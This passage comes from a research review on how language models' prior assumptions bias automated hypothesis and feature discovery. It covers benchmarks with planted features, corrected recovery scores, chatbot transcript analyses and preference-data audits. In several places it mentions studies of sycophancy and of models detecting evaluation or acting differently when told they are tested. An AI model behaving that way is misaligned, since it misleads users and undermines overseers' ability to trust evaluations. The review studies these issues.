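FDR, the feature discovery rate, is the share of planted features that the model names. RC, relationship correctness, is the average grade, from 0 to 1, for how well the model describes the effects of the features it named. Suppose the planted rule admits students with an F in math, and the model reports that students with an A in math are admitted. The model named the right feature, so its FDR is 1, but it got the effect backward, so its RC and HDR are both 0. Scoring FDR and RC separately distinguishes a model that missed math grades from one that identified them but assumed that good grades lead to admission.

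GPT-4o does the grading. On 100 pairs of hypotheses, it agreed with human annotators 89% of the time about whether the two shared a feature. It was less reliable at grading relationships, where 78% of its grades were within one point of the human grades on a five-point scale.

Liu and colleagues made the datasets harder by adding features, random errors in the outcome, distractors, or rules that combine several conditions. They mainly tested HypoGeniC, the method that proposes new features after seeing examples that earlier ones got wrong. With one feature and no complications, the best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had a discovery rate of 93.8%. Its rate fell to 40.0% with random errors in the outcome and 38.3% with distractors. Rules with two conditions were not much harder than rules with one, and two of the models did better on them. With three or four conditions, the best rate fell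 to 38.8%.

The researchers then reversed the admission rules at every level of difficulty, so that students with an F in math got in. When there were few features and simple rules, three of the four models still found the reversed rules, while GPT-4o-mini had trouble. On the more complex versions, all four had average discovery rates below 15%, and Qwen's rate dropped to zero when there were many distractors.

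This pattern fits the earlier finding that priors have more influence when the evidence is weak, because each example gives less evidence about any one part of a complex rule. But complexity also lowered the scores on the ordinary datasets, so the measure of the prior is the gap between the ordinary and reversed versions at the same difficulty, not the reversed score alone. The reversals cover only one task, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

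OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, was tested on a subset of the synthetic datasets with access to all the training data. It named 99% of the planted features, but its relationship correctness, which measures how well it described what those features do, was only 0.52.

On the real tasks, the best results came from combining the data with published research. Adding a summary of the literature to HypoGeniC raised accuracy on data from new sources by around four or five points for three of the models (from 71.2% to 75.3% for GPT-4o-mini, for example), but hardly at all for Qwen. Accuracy was much lower with the literature alone, at 59% to 63%. These figures measure prediction rather than recovery, because the true features of the real datasets are unknown and the invented datasets have no literature. In a dataset with reversed rules, the same summaries would presumably make results worse.

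### Subtracting what the model could have guessed

A recovery score gives credit for every planted feature on the model's list, including those it would have named without any data. To correct for this, an analyst makes a data-blind list with the same prompt and removes the features on it from both sides of the fraction:

corrected score = (planted features found but not on the blind list) / (planted features not on the blind list)

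Suppose a dataset has 16 planted features and the blind list names six of them. The extraction finds 13, including those six, so the uncorrected score is 13 of 16, or 81%. But only the other ten features could show that the model had used the data. It finds seven of those, so the corrected score is 70%.

The corrected score is less certain because it is based on fewer features. If the ten features are a fair sample of those a builder might have planted, a 95% interval for a score of 7 out of 10 is about 35% to 93%.

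Blind lists vary between runs, so a single list divides the planted features too sharply. The analyst can instead produce many blind lists and give each planted feature a weight of 1 − q, where q is the share of those lists that include it. Suppose four features have q values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the extraction finds the first three. The four weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 2.5. The three features found account for 1.5 of that, so the extraction scores 60%, compared with 75% if every feature counted equally.

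HypoBench shows how much difference this can make, because Liu and colleagues also had the models generate hypotheses from the task description alone. This blind method named 49% to 71% of the planted features, depending on the model, when averaged over the synthetic datasets. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. Its corrected column is calculated from the averages and assumes that each method found every feature the blind method found, which gives the lowest value consistent with those averages.

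| Method | Planted features named | Corrected, at least | Relationship correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 71% | – | 0.27 |
| Labelled examples in one prompt | 81% | 34% | 0.36 |
| Examples, then revision after errors | 70% | 0% | 0.25 |
| HypoGeniC | 95% | 83% | 0.48 |

A single prompt with examples looks nearly as good as HypoGeniC before the correction, but it may have found only a third of the features that the model couldn't guess. The methods also produce different numbers of hypotheses, and a longer list has more chances to include a planted feature.

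In the cover-letter test, a blind list could have named at most the ten targets that the advertisement mentions or implies, plus whatever the model assumes about software engineers in general. If it named exactly those ten, pairwise comparison would have a corrected score of 6 of 6. Direct prompting, which found 13 of the 16 targets, would have a corrected score between 3 of 6 and 6 of 6, depending on which three it missed.

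### Hidden rules in tables and equations

Several newer benchmarks plant relationships in tables or equations instead of texts. They test whether a model can work out what effects the properties have, but they provide little evidence of whether it can put a new property into words, because the columns already exist.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, which has 351 planted mechanisms in 15 large tables on subjects such as health and finance. The tables borrow their column names and typical values from public datasets, but the rows and the causes are new. Some columns are decoys that correlate with a real cause without affecting the outcome, and others are unrelated to everything. The system being tested receives only the table and the name of the outcome.

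Since a program generated the data, the evaluator can test a hypothesis by changing a variable in the program, generating new rows and checking whether the outcome moves as claimed. The claimed size of the effect must be within 10% of the true one. A correct claim counts towards precision even if nobody planted the effect, whereas scoring against an answer key would count it as wrong.

The best system, HypAgent, found 51% of the planted mechanisms with a precision of 0.47. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with the same underlying model, found 39% with a precision of 0.31. For 119 (69%) of the 172 mechanisms it missed, HypAgent had found a relevant variable but described the form or size of the effect wrongly. This agrees with o3's results on HypoBench.

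HypAgent's search method would also suit feature extraction. After accepting a hypothesis, HypAgent subtracts the part of the outcome that the hypothesis explains and looks for patterns in the remainder. Removing this step increased duplicate hypotheses by 69%. If the foundation had already accepted that measurable outcomes matter, it could ask only for features that explain the funding decisions that measurable outcomes don't. A proposer would then gain nothing by repeating the same stock features.

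Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, do more to stop a model from relying on prior knowledge. For their benchmark, MechHypoBench, they take a mechanism from a published paper and use it to generate responses in an unrelated real dataset. They also replace the scientific terms with neutral roles, such as the factor under study, its context and its history. Remembering the paper or knowing the subject of the dataset should therefore help a model little. The benchmark has 300 tasks, based on 244 papers in 14 fields.

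The hypotheses are free text, so Xie and colleagues score them by the predictions they lead to. A separate language model reads only the hypothesis and predicts whether the response will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The researchers then compare these predictions with what the hidden mechanism does. Two controls provide baselines for a low score. With no hypothesis, about 17% of predictions were right. With a hypothesis that didn't belong to the task, 40% were right on hard tasks and 38% on easy ones, probably because any definite hypothesis leads to definite predictions, some of which are right by luck.

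OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a library of scientific instructions, did best, scoring 65% on easy tasks and 51% on hard ones. A correct description of the mechanism in words scored 88% and 83%. The general agents with other models all scored between 28% and 34% on the hard tasks, below the mismatched hypotheses. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because some agents failed to finish many tasks and the researchers scored a missing answer as an empty hypothesis. But if an agent scored 31% overall and gave no valid answer on 86 of the 300 tasks, the most that any agent missed, its valid answers would have averaged about 37%, which is still no better than the mismatched hypotheses.

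Giving agents a summary of how the responses varied across conditions raised two agents' scores by ten points on a subset of 40 tasks. The agents could have calculated everything in the summary themselves, so part of their difficulty was finding the evidence. AutoDiscovery, the system that searches for results the model didn't predict, reached only about 27% on the same subset. It favors surprising results, which is useful to someone looking for new ideas, but this task required explaining the whole pattern, including the unsurprising parts.

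Memorization is the biggest problem with equations, because a model may already know the answer from training. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) starts from 100 well-known physics equations and rewrites them in less familiar forms. For example, the formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², could become a problem of predicting speed from energy and mass, with the answer v = √(2E/m). The benchmark has 239 problems, of which 111 are rewritten equations, according to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026). The rest combine known scientific terms with invented ones. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test its own method, cautions that rewriting doesn't remove the risk of memorization, because parts of the original equation may remain recognizable and the problem description can still suggest what kind of formula to try.

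### When a language model writes the test

People who build datasets with planted features often use a language model to choose the features, write the items, or both. If that model shares assumptions with the model being tested, the dataset may be full of features that the tested model would guess without seeing the data.

OpenHypBench is open to this objection. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed its mechanisms from the column names and the outcome, without seeing any rows, and the prompt told it to make them plausible for the subject. The answer key therefore began as something very close to the list a model would write without the data. The systems tested ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer. The strict scoring partly answers the objection, since a model that guesses the right variable will rarely also guess the size of its effect to within 10%. But a correct guess would still tell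 the model which variable to examine. Sonnet 4.6 recovered 33% of the mechanisms even when it saw only summaries and 1,000 rows and couldn't run any analysis. The comparison had no system that saw only the column names, so the share of pure guesses is unknown.

A second problem arises when a model writes the items freely. A model told to write an application that describes a failed project will probably also adopt a humble tone and add a paragraph on lessons learned. These features then appear alongside the planted one throughout the dataset but have no column in the builder's table. If the extracted features include "has a humble tone", the scoring will count a correct observation as an error. To look for such features, the builder can have an annotator mark the finished items for features outside the table, then check whether any correlate with the planted ones.

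Templates like those used for the cover letters mostly prevent this, but they make the test easier in another way, because a model may detect the repeated sentences if a feature appears in only ten wordings. Real applicants describe a failed project in hundreds of ways, and some never use the word "failed".

Planting unexpected features deals with the first problem. Before choosing any features, the builder collects data-blind lists from several models, then takes half the features from those lists and half from outside them. Each unexpected feature should be as common as an expected one, take up as much text and appear in similar places. If the extraction finds seven of eight expected features but only three of eight unexpected ones, the model's prior is a likely reason for the difference.

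The model may also miss the unexpected features because they are harder to see. To check, the builder can give an annotator model the name of each feature and measure how accurately it marks the items. If it is equally accurate for expected and unexpected features, both kinds are equally visible to a model that knows what to look for. Sixteen features are also too few for a firm conclusion, since a gap as large as seven of eight versus three of eight would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The builder would need several datasets with different features, because rerunning the same one only measures how much the model's answers vary.

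Unexpected features shouldn't be bizarre. An application that mentions a lighthouse for no reason will stand out, and the model may report the lighthouse more readily than an expected feature such as a clear budget. A description of an earlier failure is a better choice because it is ordinary but absent from the usual advice. For LLM-SRBench, experts confirmed that the invented terms were scientifically plausible. This check keeps out nonsense but may also remove some of the surprises that a test of priors needs.

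When a dataset includes an outcome, its builder can randomly choose how each feature affects it, which can produce relationships that a model wouldn't expect. In HypoBench's election task, a language model chose the features, but random numbers determined which party each one favored. Given only the task description, none of the models reached a discovery rate of 20%, while all of them exceeded 50% on the simplest versions of the admission task, where ordinary rules reward good grades.

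The foundation could also use real applications instead of synthetic ones. It could write 90 different paragraphs about failed projects and insert one into each of 90 randomly chosen applications. The surrounding text would have all the variety of human writing, and the foundation would know which applications it had changed. It could measure whether the model finds the planted feature, but it couldn't count the model's other reports as errors, because the real text contains features that nobody has listed.

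## When the dataset records the behaviour of AI models

A language model has no information about the foundation's particular applicants, but its training text probably contains a great deal about chatbots, including research on flattery (sycophancy), complaints about long answers, and developers' reports on models that detect when someone is testing them. When an analyst asks the model to describe a collection of chatbot transcripts, it may report what chatbots are known for instead of what the transcripts contain.

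Suppose the foundation runs a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, and asks a model to list the features of the chatbot's replies. The model lists "praises the applicant's project", "gives long answers" and "hedges its advice". An annotator might confirm all three, because chatbots often do these things. But the list won't help the foundation if the chatbot's real problem is quoting last year's deadline. Much of the writing about chatbots also describes older models, while analysts are mostly interested in new ones. A proposer may therefore list a habit that developers have since trained away, and miss one that no earlier model had.

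### Behaviors in 100,000 Gemini chats

In the 2026 study of Gemini transcripts, such a reputation could have influenced the results at many steps. The researchers split each of 100,000 chats into the user's turns, Gemini's written reasoning (its "thoughts") and its responses. A language model read one piece at a time and listed 10 to 20 features of it. The researchers turned these features into embeddings, clustered them separately for each kind of piece, and had a model name each cluster. This gave them 20,000 user, thought and response features. A model then read the clusters ten at a time and rated how interesting each would be to a safety researcher, from 1 to 100.

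The researchers highlighted three behaviors in Gemini's thoughts: keeping track of how many tokens it could write, considering whether a scenario was real or a role-play, and getting stuck in infinite loops.

The prompt for listing features included 23 examples, such as "Sycophantic response", "Displays evaluations awareness" and "The model is depressed". It also had an instruction not to anchor on them too much, but examples in a prompt can easily influence a model's output anyway. The behaviour involving real and role-played scenarios resembles several of the examples, including "Roleplaying", "Very realistic" and "Very fictional". Counting tokens and getting stuck in loops have no close match among the examples, so they are more likely to have come from the transcripts.

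The prompt also asked for novel or surprising behaviors, which a model reading one passage can judge only by what it expects of chatbots in general. Naming the clusters could also blur distinct behaviors, as merging could with the grant applications. If a cluster contains both "praises the user's weak poem" and "agrees with the user's correct sum", a model that knows about sycophancy might name it "sycophantic agreement", although agreeing with a correct sum isn't flattery. The final rating can't create a cluster, but it determines which ones people look at first. A model will probably give high ratings to subjects that safety researchers already write about.

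No annotator then checked each transcript for each feature. A transcript belongs to a cluster only if the model listed that feature, so the cluster's size depends partly on the model's tendency to list it. As with labels from an imperfect annotator, the reports in a cluster for a rare behaviour could be mostly false, even if the cluster's name looked right.

The researchers presented the project as preliminary. They reported no run without the examples and no data-blind list, so nobody can tell how much the examples contributed. An inexpensive control would be to repeat the first step on 1,000 chats without the examples, and again with different ones, such as "Overly blunt response" in place of "Sycophantic response". If the share of responses whose lists included sycophancy fell from 8% to 2%, the examples would have produced most of those reports.

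The researchers tested whether features of the user's turns predict features of Gemini's thoughts and responses. They trained a logistic regression for each of the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters. Most predicted poorly, and those that worked mostly captured obvious relationships. Predictions of responses containing HTTP status codes had an F1 of 0.89, and mentions of APIs (the interfaces between programs) were among the best predictors. The F1 was 0.85 for responses in Portuguese and 0.78 for thoughts about estimating someone's age, the most predictable thought cluster.

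The successes are some evidence that the labels follow the text. The labelling model read each piece separately, so it couldn't have marked a response as Portuguese just because the user wrote in Portuguese. But few people would doubt that a model can recognize Portuguese, and the result doesn't show that labels for sycophancy also follow the text. The failures are harder to interpret, because a user's turns may not determine how Gemini behaves, or the labels may be too inconsistent to predict.

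### Comparing the answers of different chatbots

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, rely less on a language model to choose the features. They feed each chatbot's responses to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 units to convert Llama's internal activity into concepts. To find what distinguishes one chatbot, they take the share of its responses that activate each unit and subtract the highest share among the other chatbots. A language model relabels the 200 units with the largest differences and summarizes them as at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checks every response against each hypothesis.

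The researchers used this method to compare Grok 4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. They concluded that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the others. For example, when a riddle about a carton of eggs asked how many had left a basket, Grok 4 pointed out the mismatch and answered for several readings. The judge found that Grok 4 asked for more context 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest. It also added disclaimers about reliability or subjectivity 20.4 points more often than the next-highest model, and acknowledged a possible misunderstanding 19.3 points more often. The phrase "clarifies ambiguities" summarises descriptions like these in a slightly flattering way, since a user might describe the same habit as asking too many questions.

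The model that wrote the hypotheses saw only the names "target" and "other", so it had little opportunity to repeat what people say about Grok. Any comparison of chatbots could use this simple precaution. The model could still rely on assumptions about chatbots in general, and the summarizing prompt again asked for the most "interesting" differences.

For comparison, two other pipelines had a language model read the chatbots' responses to each prompt and list the differences, which the researchers then summarized or clustered. When one chatbot was compared with nine, the autoencoder's hypotheses passed the judge's check more often and described larger differences. They also took 3.5 million tokens, against 25.3 million and 27.5 million for the others. When only two sets of responses were compared, the pipelines' hypotheses passed about equally often. All three pipelines used the responses,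 so these results don't show how much prior assumptions influenced any of the hypotheses.

Results were more mixed in tests with known answers. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 500 responses in 13 different tones and tried to recover each tone, then did the same for the genres of film descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the autoencoder scored 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. GPT-5, which read the two collections and described the main difference, scored 0.78 and 0.90. Direct prompting may be good enough when there is one large difference to find.

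It did worse with small, odd patterns. The researchers hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. To find pairs of units that occur together, they used normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log( p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ) / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts that activate unit i, and p(i, j) is the share that activate both units. The NPMI is 0 for unrelated units and 1 for units that occur only together. If ten of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 have many emojis, and all ten Croatian texts are among those 20, the NPMI is about 0.85. The researchers then dropped pairs whose labels have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", which removes many obvious associations. The autoencoder recovered the hidden combinations. A language model that read the same texts in ten shuffled orders found the combinations in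 only some of those orders.

The same method also found a pattern that nobody would guess from a model's reputation. In the data used to train the model Tulu 3, math prompts often went with responses containing "I hope it is correct", which the language model baseline missed. Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and used it in response to new prompts with several parts and a named character, even some coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model built on the same base, never used it.

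In another of their comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 2,000 coding problems with no system prompt, with the system prompt "[You are being evaluated]", and with one saying that it was in production. Compared with no prompt, structured thinking (breaking problems into steps) was 19 points more common with the evaluation prompt and 18 points more common with the production prompt, so the increase may come from having any such prompt at all. An analyst who knows models' reputation for behaving differently under testing might look only at the first result, which is correct, and wrongly attribute the increase to being evaluated.

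The autoencoder also has gaps. Only 61,521 of its units had labels, perhaps because its developer, Goodfire, had removed many features related to harmful content. Someone using it to look for harmful behavior could therefore miss it.

### Features of the answers people prefer

Developers also train chatbots on human choices between two responses, and analysts want to know which qualities lead people to choose a response. A language model with no access to those choices would list helpfulness, accuracy and politeness.

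In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) test whether an extraction can overcome that assumption. A language model reads one pair of responses at a time, sees which one the person chose, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method clusters the principles, keeps one per cluster, and tests whether each helps a model reproduce the choices. The principles that pass this test form a list called a constitution.

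The researchers then reversed every choice in a set of human preferences, so that the data favored the responses people had rejected. They extracted a constitution from 65 reversed pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the constitution and 66% with it. When the researchers used 324 pairs for each step, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

This test controls for priors, and GPT-4o did well on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a low score can also mean that the model applying the principles doesn't follow them. Reversing the choices tests only the direction of the principles. A proposer could pass by taking the usual list of virtues and reversing each one once the data showed a preference for the worse response. A second test covers this weakness better. The researchers built 30 pairs from three arbitrary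 rules: prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. A model couldn't have guessed these rules, and the constitutions clearly improved agreement here too.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapt the HypotheSAEs approach to the same problem. For each pair of responses, they subtract one response's embedding from the other's, then train an autoencoder with 32 units on the differences. GPT-5 names each unit after seeing five pairs with high values on that unit, without being told which response people chose. A second model marks 300 other pairs for the named feature, and the researchers drop names whose marks don't correlate significantly with the unit's values. They then use a regression to estimate how each remaining feature affects the choice, after adjusting for length.

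Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 names passed the check. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarizing data, only 4.9 passed. GPT-5 wrote the names in both cases, so a fluent name was usually not enough to pass.

They also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that people had written for their choices. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four features active for that pair. With four randomly chosen inactive features instead, the figure was 33.3%. The 60.4% alone would greatly overstate the evidence, because features such as "gives concrete, practical suggestions" match many explanations whatever the responses contain.

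The features' effects varied in ways that a fixed set of assumptions couldn't produce. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset built to train helpful and harmless assistants. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the predicted chance of winning by 31 points. To test how much this pattern mattered, the researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs that showed it most strongly, then trained a model to predict people's preferences. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

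A feature can describe the data accurately and still mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Without that context, the result looks like hostility to environmentalism, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

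The researchers also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features per dataset from each method. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The latter's features tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics, and missed the preference against refusals on LMArena. A strong prior would produce general statements, but explaining one pair at a time could also produce them. A list of features written for each dataset without seeing the data would help to separate these explanations.

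### Auditing a language model's decisions

When a language model grades essays or ranks job applicants, its decisions form a dataset of their own. Arnaudo and colleagues used their essay comparisons, in which each judge picked a winner and cited its strengths, to estimate what four models reward. This version of their statistical model assumes that

P(first essay wins) = σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ + β)

where each Δ is the first essay's lead on one quality, and σ and β have the same meaning as in the original model. If essays' scores vary widely on a quality, that quality has a large influence on the judge's decisions.

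The four judges agreed more on which qualities mattered than on how much each mattered. For the persuasive essays, control of the thesis had almost the same weight for all four (0.94 to 1.01), while the weight for control of individual sentences ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. Ranking the essays by total score also gave much the same order as human graders had, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 for the English learners' essays and 0.77 to 0.86 for the persuasive essays.

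These correlations support the totals but not how the method divides them among features. An essay that leads by 2 on vocabulary and 0 on organization has the same predicted chance of winning as one that leads by 1 on each. Only the judge's stated reasons distinguish the two cases, and the judge wrote them after its verdict. It could have chosen the winner for its length and then cited qualities that good essays are supposed to have. The earlier finding that the essays' scores modestly improved predictions of what the judge cited partly controls for the judge's prior assumptions. A stronger control would be to correct the spelling in half of the essays and check whether the judge's verdicts change along with its reasons.

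### Labels for the units inside a network

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a similar problem when they use a language model to label a network's units, much as HypotheSAEs does. They usually score each label by how well it predicts the unit's activity on other texts. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 units, then used each label to sort 20 new examples by whether the unit was active on them. It was right 86.6% of the time for a network designed to be easy to interpret and 66.7% for an ordinary network of the same width, where guessing would score 50%.

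A high score shows that the label fits the unit, but not that the network learned the concept during training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying the same procedure to versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with the trained values replaced by random numbers. They trained autoencoders on both the real and the random versions, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 units from each autoencoder and predict where they would be active.

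The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained network but replaced its input with fresh noise for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores fell to near chance, so Llama wasn't getting good scores by writing labels that would suit any unit.

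The labels for the random networks were therefore often accurate, but the units themselves were simple. Many responded to just one word or a few, which a random network can do because the same word always enters it in the same form. The researchers measured this with entropy:

H = −∑ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a unit's activity that falls on token t. A unit that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, where units tend to represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks it stayed lower. An analyst who wants to claim that a network has learned a concept should therefore report the scores for a random version as well, and check whether the unit responds to more than a particular word.

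This matters less when the autoencoder is used only to analyse other models' text, as in the comparison of chatbots. There, a unit has to detect something in the responses, whether because of its training or because of the form of the input. A unit that responded only to the word "hope" would have been enough to detect the habit that Tulu 3 had picked up.
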